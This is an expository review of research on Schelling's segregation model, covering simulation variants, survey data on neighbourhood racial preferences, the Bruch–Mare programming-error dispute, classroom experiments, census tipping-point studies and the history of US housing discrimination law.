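Programmers have to settle many details that Schelling left open, often without comment. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 sets of rules on boards of 100 by 100 squares, varying the threshold and the density for each. The rules differed in where discontented agents search, whether they will move to any vacancy, only to a better place or only to a satisfactory one, how many places they inspect before giving up, and whether several agents can share a square.

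Under 14 of the 54 sets of rules, the board became separated above a certain threshold and stayed separated at all higher ones. Under 20, it became separated but was mixed again at still higher thresholds. Under 10, it never clearly separated, often because agents searched only nearby and either took any vacancy or soon gave up. Under the remaining 10, which of these happened depended on how far agents searched. Schelling's main finding, that moderate demands can separate a board, therefore holds under most of the rules but not all.

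How much agents must demand before the board separates depends on how far they search. When agents chose among vacancies anywhere, the board separated at a threshold of about 0.35 and formed compact clusters. When they took the nearest acceptable place, as Schelling's agents did, it separated at about 0.45 and formed long, finger-like clusters. A short move leaves an agent among many of its old neighbours and unsettles only agents nearby. On crowded boards the difference vanished, because even agents who preferred a short move had to go far to find a place.

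At high thresholds the outcome is mixed again because agents do not coordinate their moves. Suppose agents want 70 per cent of their neighbours to be like them and will move only to a place where this is so. On a random board with large neighbourhoods, about half the neighbours are like them at almost every place. Nobody can move, so the board stays mixed although nearly everyone is discontented. If enough agents moved together, they could create the places they want. Gauvin and colleagues' frozen boards have the same cause.

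### Mixed and separated areas in one city

So far, everyone on a board has had the same threshold. If thresholds vary within each type, a single board can contain all-plus areas, all-zero areas and areas where both types live side by side. This happens if a substantial share of both types is either very tolerant (thresholds below a fifth) or very demanding (thresholds above two-thirds). In simulations on a 50-by-50 board with 2 per cent of the squares vacant, these patterns depended little on the other settings.

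When Rifaki gave agents different thresholds, the least tolerant ones caused the board to separate even though the average threshold was moderate, so the average alone can be a poor guide to separation.

### Cities that people can leave

On a closed board, the number of each type is fixed, so neither can take over the city. *Symmetric preferences, asymmetric outcomes* (van Dissel, Pham and Merbis, 2026) removes that limit. Each home in its model is vacant or holds a resident of type A or B. There are no thresholds or payoffs. Residents arrive and leave at fixed rates, which their neighbours change. An A resident attracts other As to vacant homes next door and drives out neighbouring Bs, with strength *r*c. A separate tendency, with strength *r*s, attracts the opposite type and drives out the same type. Both types follow the same rules.

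If *r*s is larger than *r*c, neighbours are of different types more often than they would be by chance. If *r*c is somewhat larger than *r*s, each type forms clusters, but the two remain about equally numerous. Above a critical value of *r*c, one type dominates the city. When one type has a small lead, more of the vacant homes are next to its members, so more of that type move in, and ordinary arrivals and departures no longer cancel the lead. The rules favour neither type, so which one comes to dominate is a matter of chance.

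Ignoring the positions of the homes, the researchers calculated this critical value as

*r*c = 1/4 + 3*r*s + *m*/8

where *m* is the ratio of the basic rate of leaving to the basic rate of arriving. If *m* is 1 and *r*s is 0.5, the formula gives about 1.9, whereas in simulations the change came at about 3.8. The formula therefore explains why a takeover happens but not when. Unlike Rifaki's closed boards, the open city does have a critical point, where a disturbance can influence homes at any distance.

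### Agents run by language models

In some recent simulations, the agents are large language models, AI programs trained on vast amounts of writing to produce text. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, put one such agent on a 20-by-20 board among agents that followed the ordinary rule. It read descriptions of its neighbours and counted which were similar to it, but Schelling's rule still decided whether it moved. The share of contented agents changed over time as in the ordinary model, but the simulation took much more computing, and some of the smaller language models failed at the counting. This shows that a language model can carry out a step of the rule, but not that people follow the rule. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), language-model households choose among Chicago's census tracts and give written reasons. The paper notes that very different reasoning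 can produce the same level of segregation, so even a perfect match with the city's map would not show that residents had those reasons. A model may also have learned about Chicago's segregation from its training text. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), which used a variant of Schelling's model, calls experiments with human participants a crucial next step.

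## What surveys and laboratory experiments show about people

The models assume that people want a certain mixture of neighbours and choose homes without looking ahead. Sociologists have tested the first assumption by asking people which neighbourhoods they would live in. Economists and mathematicians have tested the second by watching what people do when they are paid or scored according to rules like Schelling's.

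### What people in Detroit said they would accept

In 1976 the sociologist Reynolds Farley and colleagues showed people in the Detroit area five cards. Each card depicted 15 houses in three rows of five, with the respondent's own house in the middle and a different mixture of black and white households around it. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine that they had found an attractive house there that they could afford, and whether they would move in. Researchers used the cards again in 1992. Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, give the percentages who said yes:

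| Respondents | Neighbours of the other race (of 14) | 1976 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 95.8 | 90.8 |
| | 1 | 70.5 | 82.6 |
| | 3 | 48.6 | 66.2 |
| | 5 | 25.5 | 40.9 |
| | 8 | 15.7 | 28.1 |
| Black | 0 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
| | 4 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| | 7 | 99.5 | 97.6 |
| | 12 | 95.4 | 85.8 |
| | 14 | 37.5 | 27.7 |

Neither the typical white respondent nor the typical black respondent matched Schelling's threshold of one half, at which an agent accepts up to seven unlike neighbours out of 14. The median white respondent would have accepted about 20 per cent black neighbours in 1976 and about 30 per cent in 1992, which correspond to thresholds of 80 and 70 per cent. Most black respondents had thresholds well below one half. In both years, more than 85 per cent of black respondents would have moved in with only two black neighbours out of 14, though far fewer would have moved in with none.

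A mixed area could satisfy the median respondent in each group, as in Schelling's example of whites who want two-thirds of an area and blacks who want one-fifth. But in the bounded-neighbourhood model with equal groups and straight-line tolerance schedules, a mixture lasts only if the median white resident accepts more than 1.5 blacks per white, and the median white respondent in 1992 accepted about 0.4. A house in an area with three or four black neighbours out of 14 would have appealed to nearly every black respondent but to at most about two-thirds of white respondents, so ordinary turnover would tend to raise the black share.

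The cards measure only willingness to move in, and people may judge the place where they already live differently. White respondents saw no card with more than eight black neighbours. The answers also don't show people's reasons. Some white respondents may have taken the number of black neighbours as a sign of poverty or falling house prices. Some black respondents may have refused the all-white street because they expected hostility there, in which case their "preference" was partly a response to other people's discrimination.

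### Ideal neighbourhoods

Between 1992 and 1994, interviewers for the Multi-City Study of Urban Inequality showed respondents a card with 15 empty houses and asked them to create their ideal neighbourhood by filling the 14 houses around their own with black, white, Hispanic and Asian households. In Bruch and Mare's analysis of the answers from Los Angeles and Boston, the most popular choice among black respondents was a neighbourhood about 35 per cent black with a mixture of the other groups, while a smaller number wanted only black neighbours. Some white respondents also wanted a mixed neighbourhood, but white respondents were much more likely than black respondents to want only neighbours from their own group.

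In *Understanding the social context of the Schelling Segregation model*, Clark and Fossett used the Los Angeles survey answers to count how many respondents gave their own group at least three of the eight houses closest to their home. The share was 60 per cent for black respondents, 66 for Hispanic, 72 for white and 75 for Asian. Clark and Fossett concluded that no mixture could satisfy all the groups.

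The arithmetic supports them when four groups share one area, since four groups cannot each have three places out of eight, though two groups could. The neighbourhood a person considers ideal is also different from the minimum they would accept. Judging by the Detroit cards, many people would live happily in a neighbourhood somewhat different from the one they would draw for themselves.

### Survey answers in simulated cities

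In 1991 the geographer William Clark compared survey answers with Schelling's tolerance schedules. According to Bruch and Mare, he argued that the two look similar, but he assumed that each person follows a threshold.

Clark and Fossett later pointed out that a minority can want evenly mixed areas and end up segregated because it is a minority. Suppose a city is 20 per cent black and every black household lives in an area that is half black. Those areas then contain 40 per cent of the city's households, and the other 60 per cent live in all-white areas. The dissimilarity index is 0.75, although no black household lives in a majority-black area.

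Clark and Fossett then simulated a city with three groups of almost equal size, one of them richer than the other two. Each household judged a place by the 40 nearest homes, giving equal weight to housing quality, the neighbours' income and the share of its own group. Segregation stayed low when every household wanted 20 per cent of its neighbours to be from its own group. It rose quickly to a high level when they all wanted 40 per cent, and higher targets added little. The two poorer groups separated from each other as well as from the richer one, as minorities do in many American cities. Clark and Fossett noted that theories of discrimination by whites do not predict this.

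The jump between 20 and 40 per cent is largely arithmetic, because three equal groups cannot each make up more than a third of an area. The surveys supplied only the range of targets, and the simulated households did not follow particular respondents' answers. Clark and Fossett concluded that preferences like those in the surveys, together with differences in income, could divide a city without any discrimination, but that discrimination may divide it too. They inferred that ending discrimination would probably not integrate cities quickly.

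### The dispute over smooth preferences

Bruch and Mare doubted that people have thresholds. In both surveys, a neighbourhood's appeal changed gradually with its mix of residents, with no sharp drop at any point. Bruch and Mare reasoned that Schelling's result might not apply to people who notice every small change.

However, a gradual change across a sample does not rule out individual thresholds. A respondent can only say yes or no to each Detroit card. If people stop saying yes at different cards, the number of yes answers falls gradually even if each person has a sharp limit. Bruch and Mare found smooth curves even when they allowed for differences between people, but they acknowledged that the data might be too coarse to reveal thresholds.

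#### What Bruch and Mare simulated

Their board had 500 by 500 squares, 15 per cent of them vacant, and equal numbers of black and white agents. An agent's neighbourhood was the 24 squares around it. At each turn, one agent compared its home with every vacancy and chose a place with a probability proportional to

e^(*βF*(*q*))

where *q* is the share of like neighbours there. With a threshold, *F*(*q*) is 1 if *q* is at least one half and 0 otherwise. With a linear preference, *F*(*q*) is simply *q*. As in Zhang's logit rule, a higher *β* means fewer chance moves.

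The board started evenly mixed. After a million turns, the dissimilarity index was about 0.1 with the linear preference and about four times as high with Schelling's rule, under which agents make no mistakes. Bruch and Mare reported that raising *β* from 1 to as much as 55 left the linear result almost unchanged, and that preferences estimated from the Detroit and Multi-City answers also produced very little segregation. They concluded, in an article that won three prizes, that race preferences alone might not explain the segregation of American cities.

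They argued that chance moves add up if people respond to small changes. When a few whites happen to move into a black area, the area becomes slightly more attractive to other whites and slightly less attractive to its black residents, so more whites follow. If people respond only when the racial mix crosses a threshold, the first few arrivals don't change anyone's opinion of the area.

#### Where the error lay

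van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, rebuilt the model and got different results. To guard against mistakes of their own, they had different programmers write it twice, in different languages. At *β* = 1 they also found that linear preferences left the board mixed. But at that value, an agent with a threshold who chooses between equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable places picks an unacceptable one 27 per cent of the time. When *β* was above 3, the board separated with both kinds of preference. At 55, after a million turns, it was more separated with the linear preference than with the threshold. The survey-based preferences also produced strong segregation.

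A simple version with two areas explains why *β* matters so much. All the blacks start in one area and all the whites in the other, and at each step everyone chooses again. If *m* is the share of each group in its original area, its share after the next step is

e^(*βm*) / (e^(*βm*) + e^(*β*(1 − *m*)))

| Step | Share in original area, *β* = 1 | Share in original area, *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
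| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% |
| 3 | 56% | 93% |
| Long run | 50% | 93% |

When the areas are almost evenly mixed, each step multiplies any remaining imbalance by about *β*/2, so the imbalance shrinks toward zero if *β* is below 2 and grows if *β* is above 2. Bruch and Mare had worked through this two-area version only for *β* = 1.

In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), Bruch and Mare confirmed that an error in their computer program had made their results wrong for higher values of *β* and for the survey-based preferences. With the corrected program, answers from the 1992 Detroit survey led to high segregation. Bruch and Mare withdrew their earlier conclusion and accepted that realistic preferences can segregate a city.

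#### What stood afterwards

When preferences are weak (low *β*), threshold preferences still produce more segregation on the board than linear preferences do, for the reason Bruch and Mare originally gave.

When preferences are strong, their shape affects how quickly separation develops. An agent with a linear preference leaves an area that is 60 per cent its own type for one that is 80 per cent, so areas keep becoming more uniform, whereas an agent with a threshold is equally happy in both. At *β* = 55, the board with linear preferences reached its maximum separation after about three million turns, while the board with thresholds was still becoming more separated. Bruch and Mare expected both to reach the same level, and said van de Rijt and colleagues had found a difference only because their simulations stopped after a million turns. But a million turns on this board give each agent fewer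 than five chances to move. For actual households, as on Pancs and Vriend's ring, the speed may therefore matter more than the final level.

The two sides also disagreed about agents who want mixture. Van de Rijt and colleagues tried a payoff that was highest at exactly half and half, fell to a quarter of that among only like neighbours, and fell to nothing among only unlike ones. With a high *β*, this payoff separated the board more than one that was equally high for every mixture between a quarter and three-quarters. Bruch and Mare replied that hardly anyone has such a pointed preference. In 1992, at least 85 per cent of black respondents in Detroit accepted anything from four to 12 white neighbours out of 14. The index stayed at about 0.1 when Bruch and Mare gave all agents the preferences of these black respondents, but became very high when they used those of the white respondents.

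In both sets of simulations, people who accept a wide range of mixtures can keep an area mixed, because a small change in the mixture gives them no reason to leave.

Surveys may overstate how strongly race affects actual moves. According to van de Rijt and colleagues, the preference estimated for white respondents in the Multi-City Study rises by about 11.5 on the scale of *βF*(*q*) between an area with no white neighbours and an all-white one. With a linear preference and *β* = 1, it rises by only 1. But nothing except race varied between neighbourhoods in the surveys, whereas actual movers also care about rents, schools and the journey to work. Bruch and Mare treated everything that a study leaves out as part of the randomness. van de Rijt and colleagues objected that such concerns last. Someone who accepts an unwelcome mixture in order to live near work will stay there, whereas Bruch and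 Mare's agents choose afresh each time. Measuring the effect of race on actual moves requires records of where people moved and what else was available to them.

### Eight students in a circle

In an experiment, researchers can set people's preferences and observe only how they choose. Benito, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential vs. Simultaneous Schelling Models*, did this with students at two Spanish universities. Each group of eight students represented a ring, with four wearing white scarves and four wearing red, in alternating order. Each student earned two euros if at least one of their two neighbours had the same colour at the end, and nothing otherwise.

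In the first version, students took turns, and each could see what the earlier ones had done. Schelling's rule leads to complete separation in three moves:

```
start           +0+0+0+0
after 1 move    0++0+0+0
after 2 moves   0+++00+0
after 3 moves   0++++000
```

All four groups ended like this after three moves. In three of them, the first, fourth and seventh students moved, as the rule predicts. In the other group, the first student stayed although neither neighbour matched, apparently expecting that the others would have to move. They did, and the student earned two euros. Schelling's agents never wait for others to move, but the group still separated.

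In the second version, all eight students in a group decided at once, so a student could move next to someone who was also leaving. Sixty-four students played this game in eight groups. Every group reached an arrangement that paid everyone within two rounds, and two groups did so in the first. The first round usually produced a few pairs or larger groups of one colour, and students without a matching neighbour then joined them. Joining was safe if students could expect those who already had a matching neighbour to stay.

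Six or seven of the eight groups ended completely separated (the paper gives both figures). The others ended in alternating pairs, `++00++00`, which paid everyone just as much.

Benito and colleagues then ran the simultaneous game with another 64 students and charged half a euro for each move. The number of moves fell from 61 to 33, but seven of the eight groups still separated completely. Some students may have waited for others to move, and some may have disliked paying. Benito-Ostolaza, Brañas Garza and colleagues later worked out in *Strategic behaviour in Schelling dynamics* (2015) that rational players who must pay to move may do best to stay where they are and let others move. Most of their new experiments also ended in full segregation.

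The circle of eight is a weak test of whether people separate more than they need to. Only 12 arrangements of the two colours give everyone a matching neighbour, and eight of them separate the colours completely, so groups that picked one of the 12 at random would separate two times out of three. Across all three versions, 17 or 18 of the 20 groups did so, which is only moderately more than chance. A longer ring would allow many more mixed arrangements in which every player is content. The experiment gives better evidence that people can reach an equilibrium, since every group did so quickly, with or without a fixed order of turns. The payoff gave the students no reason to value a mixed neighbourhood, so the experiment cannot show what happens when people do value one.

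### Four games on a classroom screen

Tsvetkova, Nilsson and colleagues (2015), in *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms*, tested that case with 399 pupils aged 16 to 19 from 20 Swedish school classes. Each class of 13 to 25 pupils used tablets to move coloured figures on a six-by-six board shown on a shared screen. They played in real time and could talk to one another. A game ended when nobody wanted to move or after two minutes, and only the score at the end counted. The incentive was social, since the pupils knew that everyone would see the final scores on the screen.

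Each class played four games in random order. The researchers also simulated each game with agents who moved only to better places:

| Game | What earned a high score | Simulated agents | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Enough neighbours of one's own colour, as in Schelling's model | Separated | Separated, slightly more than the agents |
| Diverse | A mixture, with no preference for one's own colour | Mixed | Mixed |
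| Same and Diverse | A mixture, but own colour better than the other | Separated | Mostly mixed |
| Same or Different | Neighbours all alike or all unlike | Less separated than the pupils | No stable pattern in most classes |

In the Same game, 17 of the 20 classes split into two groups, and nearly all settled within 30 seconds. Here pupils did look ahead a little, avoiding the border between the colours, where someone else's move could easily lower their score. As a result, they separated slightly more than the simulated agents.

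The Same and Diverse game uses the kind of peaked payoff that produced segregation on Pancs and Vriend's boards, and here too most of the simulated agents ended up among their own colour. The pupils, however, kept the board mixed because they moved whenever their score was below the maximum, often within seconds, and seemed to choose the new square almost at random instead of looking for a better one. When Tsvetkova and colleagues reprogrammed their agents to behave in the same way, the results came closer to those of the pupils.

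The Same or Different game tested coordination. Pupils shouted suggestions, and four classes tried one of them, gathering all the yellow figures at the top. But a single blue figure among the yellows got the highest possible score, because all its neighbours were unlike it, and it lowered the scores of everyone around it. One or two such players were enough to ruin the plan. Three classes formed, or nearly formed, a checkerboard instead.

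Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that the models should not serve as an argument against teaching people the benefits of diversity. Most classes in their experiment did not divide, which is evidence against the claim that a peaked payoff must divide people. But the pupils stayed mixed by moving constantly, and they could move quickly and without penalty. A family whose street is good but not ideal rarely moves again within the year, and it seldom picks its next home at random. In the 2016 journal version, Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote that their experiments best represent small, fast-changing situations, such as choosing whom to talk to at a party or where to sit in an office without fixed desks. The researchers also set the pupils' scores, so the pupils' moves don't show whom they would want to live beside.

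## What census data and the historical record show

The United States census counts residents by race every ten years in *tracts*, areas of about 4,000 people. Surveys and experiments show what people want and how they choose, while census counts show which neighbourhoods changed and by how much. The counts can't show why, because very different preferences can produce the same residential pattern. Economists have therefore looked for a more specific sign of Schelling's mechanism, a neighbourhood whose racial mix changes slowly until it reaches a certain point and then changes fast.

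### A break in the growth of white populations

Card, Mas and Rothstein carried out the best-known search for a tipping point in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008). They started from a version of the bounded-neighbourhood model in which homes go to the highest bidder, and counted everyone except non-Hispanic whites as the minority.

A made-up example shows how their tipping point arises. Let *m* be the minority share of an area with a fixed number of homes. The last white household needed to fill the remaining homes will pay a rent of 100 + 60*m* − 250*m*². This first rises with *m*, because the area needs fewer white households and the least keen drop out, and then falls, because whites dislike a large minority share. The last minority household to get a home will pay *B* − 40*m*, where *B* stands for minority demand. The area settles where the two rents are equal:

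| Minority demand (*B*) | Minority share where the area settles |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% |
| 105 | 6% |
| 109 | 14% |
| 110 | 20% |
| 111 | 100% |

Demand rises smoothly, but the mixture disappears between 110 and 111, because minority households then outbid whites at every minority share. The tipping point is a minority share of 20 per cent. If demand falls back to 109 after the minority share has passed 26 per cent, the whites do not return, because minority households still outbid them above that share.

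In Schelling's model of crossing arches, an unstable mixture could move either way. Card and colleagues define the tipping point as the last stable mixture, which an area can leave only towards a larger minority share. This explains why a city has neighbourhoods just below the tipping point.

To find tipping points in the census, Card and colleagues used a *regression-discontinuity design*, which compares cases just below a threshold with cases just above it. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a sudden difference in their outcomes suggests that the threshold is the cause. The researchers related each tract's minority share at the start of a decade to the change in its white population over that decade, measured as a percentage of the tract's total starting population.

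The thresholds were unknown, so the researchers estimated one for each city and decade. Their preferred method set the threshold at the minority share where a tract's white population grew as fast as the city's average. Searching for a jump and measuring it in the same data exaggerates its size, so they used two-thirds of each city's tracts to locate the threshold and the remaining third to measure the jump.

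The data covered more than 100 metropolitan areas from 1970 to 2000. Tipping points mostly lay between 5 and 20 per cent minority, with averages of 12 per cent in the 1970s and 14 per cent in the next two decades. White population growth was lower just above the tipping point than just below it, by 12 percentage points in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s. In a tract of 4,000 people, a 12-point difference is 480 white residents over ten years. Chicago in the 1970s had a tipping point of 5.7 per cent, where white population growth dropped by about 30 points. Pittsburgh in the 1980s showed no clear drop.

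Card and colleagues also tested whether tipping points are higher where whites are more tolerant, as in their model. They built an index of white attitudes from four questions in a national survey, including whether whites have a right to keep blacks out of their neighbourhoods. Other things being equal, the tipping point was about 7.5 percentage points higher in a city with San Diego's attitudes than in one with Memphis's. Tipping points were lower in cities with severe riots in the 1960s or high murder rates.

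Part of the white shortfall they measured was white households not moving into homes that might otherwise have been built, rather than white residents fleeing from new neighbours. Minority populations grew hardly any faster above the tipping point than below it, so the shortfall appeared mostly as slower growth in total population. In the 1990s, though, among tracts with almost no open land, the white population fell behind by 4.7 points at the tipping point and the minority population gained 4.7, as in a model with a fixed number of homes. In the other tracts, minority growth offset less than half of the white shortfall, and construction of new homes dropped sharply at the tipping point.

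### The whitest neighbourhoods changed too

Easterly (2009) analysed the same census data in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* and came to the opposite conclusion. In Easterly's version of Schelling's model, an area that is *w* per cent white keeps its mixture if exactly *w* per cent of whites would accept it. If most whites want an area to be around 75 per cent white, the tipping point is at about 86 per cent. Areas above it become almost entirely white, and areas below it lose all their white residents. The model therefore predicts that the whitest areas will stay white.

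Easterly fitted a flexible curve to the change in the white share of about 41,000 tracts between 1970 and 2000. The white share fell by at least 50 percentage points in nearly a tenth of the tracts. But the curve showed no high white share at which neighbourhoods held steady. When Easterly allowed for differences among 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point. Neighbourhoods that were initially mostly white lost more of their white share than mixed ones did.

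The disagreement is partly about what to compare a neighbourhood with. Over these 30 years the white population of the tracts grew by 15 per cent while the non-white population nearly tripled, so the average tract's white share fell by 18.5 points. Few tracts could have kept their white share, whatever white residents did. Card and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each tract with its city's average. Easterly's coefficients are also partly consistent with their result. The simplest equation implies that a tract lost about 16 points of its white share if it was all white in 1970, about 28 if it was 85 per cent white, and about 13 if it was half white. The largest of these losses is near the average tipping point that Card and colleagues estimated.

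Another of Easterly's objections, which is harder to answer, is that a break shows that a mixture is unstable at one point, but not that the neighbourhood will go all the way to one extreme. If a third of whites accept an area that is 30 per cent white, a third want 60 per cent and a third want 90, an area that slips below 90 per cent will settle at a new mixture after the most demanding third leave. A break of 12 points in a decade fits this modest adjustment as well as it fits complete turnover.

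Easterly acknowledged that tipping might describe earlier decades better. Card and colleagues cite sociologists who found that in the 1940s and 1950s, areas with more than a few black residents became almost entirely black within ten years. Black families also had few other places to live in those decades.

### White growth in the suburbs

In *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, Davis, Easton and Thies (2025) reanalyzed the breaks and found that many came from suburbs that whites were moving into, not from neighborhoods they were leaving. They began with Chicago in the 1970s, for which Card and colleagues had plotted averages of groups of tracts. Davis and colleagues plotted each tract separately. Below the tipping point, some tracts lost nearly all their white residents, while others gained white residents numbering more than three times the tract's original population.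 The tracts with the largest gains were thinly populated suburbs.

The measure divides the change in a suburb's white population by its original total population. Suppose a new suburb has 950 white and 50 minority residents, and 1,000 whites move in, so its white growth is 100 per cent. A nearby suburb with 930 white and 70 minority residents gains 700 whites, or 70 per cent. If the tipping point lies between 5 and 7 per cent minority, the comparison shows a 30-point drop in white growth across it, even though nobody has left either suburb and both have a larger white share than before.

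Davis and colleagues therefore divided the tracts into three groups and measured the break in each, using the tipping points and statistical method of the original study. They defined a *cluster* as a set of adjoining tracts in which the same group is the largest. City tracts count as near a minority cluster if they lie within two tracts of its border. The April 2025 version of their paper gives these breaks in white population growth, in percentage points:

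| Decade | All tracts | City, near a minority cluster | City, far from one | Suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | −12.1 | −6.8 | −1.8* | −13.8 |
| 1980s | −13.6 | −2.3 | −0.8* | −19.6 |
| 1990s | −7.3 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −3.3* |

\* not statistically distinguishable from zero

City tracts far from minority clusters are the cleanest test of the bounded-neighbourhood model, because neither nearby minority areas nor new suburban building affects the results. In that model only the tract's own mixture matters, so these tracts should tip like any others, yet the effect there was small or absent. Near minority clusters, whites did leave as minority residents arrived, but the break averaged about five points, less than half the average for all tracts.

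The suburban breaks of the 1970s and 1980s were large, but the white share fell by 25 percentage points or more in only about 4 per cent of suburban tracts in the 1970s and 2 per cent in the 1980s. It fell that much in a quarter of city tracts near minority clusters in the 1970s. The suburban breaks reflect what Davis and colleagues call *biased white suburbanization*. White households moved to the suburbs in great numbers and favoured the ones with the fewest minority residents. Race influenced where they went, but they were avoiding mixed places where they had never lived, whereas tipping means that residents leave when others arrive.

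In a 2024 draft, Davis and colleagues had gone further. They compared only tracts close to the threshold, as statisticians now recommend, instead of fitting one curve to the whole range, and they left out tracts whose population had grown by more than 60 per cent. All the significant breaks then became "precisely-measured zeros". The 2025 versions withdraw this stronger claim and report smaller effects near minority clusters. The April version still reports no significant break when the newer method is used with tracts weighted by population, but the researchers add that this may be taking the idea of a strict jump too seriously. A steep slope around the tipping point would support Schelling's argument equally well, and a true jump would look like a slope in the data if census tracts did not match the areas residents care about.

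### Change at the edges

In the spatial proximity model, a tract's position affects how likely it is to change. If white households cared only about the mix in their own tract, a tract with a 10 per cent minority share would be equally likely to change wherever it lay. On a checkerboard with a straight border between the types, an agent deep inside its own area has eight like neighbours out of eight, while an agent on the border has five. If two of those five leave and the other type replaces them, the border agent is outnumbered, and if it leaves too, the next agent loses a like neighbour. Agents in the interior keep all eight like neighbours until the border reaches them.

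Davis and colleagues compared the two models in simulated cities of 400 neighbourhoods, where 80 per cent of residents were white. Whites strongly preferred white neighbours, and minority residents had no preference. When households considered only their own neighbourhood, minority areas stayed scattered where the random start had put them. When households also considered the surrounding neighbourhoods, the same random start produced large clusters. The researchers then raised the minority share of the city from 20 to 25 per cent. In the first model, big changes were no more likely near a cluster than far from one. In the second, they occurred mainly along the edges of clusters.

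American cities looked like the second version. In 1970, 89 per cent of metropolitan residents lived in clusters of at least five tracts where their own group was the largest, and in 2000 it was still 80 per cent. Over half of the tracts whose white share fell by 25 percentage points or more in the 1970s lay directly on a border between clusters. About 80 per cent either lay on a border or were connected to one by an unbroken chain of tracts whose white share had also fallen that much. The same pattern held in the 1980s and 1990s.

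The minority share changed less abruptly across the border of a minority cluster than the bounded-neighbourhood model implies, and the difference narrowed over time. In 1970 the share averaged 76 per cent in the tracts just inside a cluster and 19 per cent in those just outside. By 2000 the averages were 70 and 29 per cent.

Card and colleagues had considered this possibility under the name "expanding ghetto" and rejected it. They found the largest breaks far from existing minority areas. In the 1980s, the break was about 21 points in tracts more than five miles from any tract that was at least 60 per cent minority, and about five points in tracts within two miles of one. Davis and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that the remote tracts were mostly suburbs, where white arrivals produced the break.

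Change at the edges fits Schelling's checkerboard, but other mechanisms could also produce it. An estate agent who shows black buyers homes only near existing black households would move the border outwards one street at a time. Households that sort by income, regardless of race, might do the same. In *Strong Spatial Spillovers Determine Neighborhood Shape and Neighborhood Change*, a 2026 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Aliprantis and Lin modelled a row of locations whose quality depends partly on the incomes of residents there and next door. In their model, richer households outbid poorer ones for the better locations.

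In Aliprantis and Lin's example with eight locations, only one arrangement was stable when neighbouring incomes had no influence. Moderate influence allowed three stable arrangements, and strong influence allowed 31. Stronger influence also made clusters larger and more resistant to small disturbances, but a large enough disturbance could change them rapidly, mostly at their edges and in isolated spots. The model leaves out race, discrimination and foresight, so it does not measure how much income matters in any city. But because it produces change at cluster edges without race, that pattern alone is not enough to establish racial preference.

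Davis and colleagues doubt that income explains the racial clusters. White and minority incomes overlapped a great deal, so if people had sorted by income, the groups would have lived together more than they did. They accept that their evidence is not causal. The bounded-neighbourhood model can also reproduce any map if one assumes that each tract has its own appeal to each group. But one would also have to assume that those appeals changed along the borders in every decade, whereas the spatial model predicts change there without further assumptions.

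Evidence from individual streets more directly supports the idea that people respond to the race of their neighbours, on a scale far smaller than a census tract. Bayer, Casey and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change*, compared homeowners who got a new neighbour of a different race next door with others on the same block whose new neighbour lived slightly farther away. Both Black and white homeowners were more likely to move when the new neighbour was next door. The two groups had the same schools and shops, and much the same prospects for house prices, so the difference must come largely from the neighbour next door.

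### Owners, renters and other places to go

A household's reaction to a changing neighbourhood also depends on what it stands to gain or lose. In Schelling's model, nobody pays for a home. Dorn, who had criticised this omission in earlier work, published a new version in 2026 that includes renters, homeowners and expectations about the future. White households that expect prices to fall have a reason not to buy, and those that already own expect to lose money by staying. White renters gain from falling rents, so they have a reason to stay or even move in. Expectations can therefore speed up tipping without anyone becoming less tolerant.

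Dorn extended Card and colleagues' method to the years from 1970 to 2010. In neighbourhoods that tipped, the white homeowner population fell significantly more than the white renter population. Areas that started with more homeowners changed faster and had larger declines in house prices. Card and colleagues had found little reaction in prices, with breaks of at most 1.5 per cent in rents and between 0.4 and 3.6 per cent in home values. Averaging owners and renters might hide the difference Dorn found. But homeowners are also more common in suburbs, so an estimate using Card and colleagues' method has to separate homeowners' response from the suburban growth that Davis and colleagues uncovered.

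Schelling noted that tolerance is relative, since a white resident who leaves early may simply have a better place to go. The economist Peter Blair took up this point in *Beyond Racial Attitudes* (2023), which studies tipping points in census tracts and, according to Davis and colleagues, the role of "outside options". If cheap new suburbs open up, white residents may start to leave at a minority share they would once have accepted, so a low tipping point does not directly measure prejudice. Governments shaped these options by building roads, insuring loans and, for decades, allowing developers to refuse black buyers.

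### What law and discrimination did

Black and white Americans became segregated in a housing market restricted by laws, property deeds and professional rules. In 1910 Baltimore passed an ordinance that barred black people from moving to blocks with a white majority, and white people from moving to blocks with a black majority. Other cities copied it until the Supreme Court struck down such laws in 1917. Developers and homeowners then relied more on *restrictive covenants*, clauses in property deeds that banned sale or rental to black people and often to other groups. Courts enforced them until 1948. From 1924 the national association of estate agents instructed members, in its code of ethics, not to bring into a neighbourhood people whose race would lower property values.

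Federal lending rules spread these practices. The Federal Housing Administration, founded in 1934 to insure mortgages, treated racially mixed areas as bad risks and recommended covenants in its manual for valuers. Its insurance made it cheap for white families to buy new suburban houses that black families with the same income could not buy. Congress did not prohibit discrimination in the sale and rental of housing until the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Davis and colleagues cite Richard Rothstein's *The Color of Law: A Forgotten History of How Our Government Segregated America* (2017) on the government's role.

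The first argument that these laws and rules, rather than mild preferences, made American segregation is the timing. The checkerboard needs no laws, but segregation rose while they were in force. Logan and Parman (2025), in *Racial Residential Segregation in the United States*, describe a measure based on the order in which census takers went from door to door in 1880 and 1940. It compares the number of black households that had a white next-door neighbour to the number expected if race made no difference. They had earlier used it to find that segregation rose across the whole country between those years, which the tipping of a few big-city neighbourhoods cannot explain.

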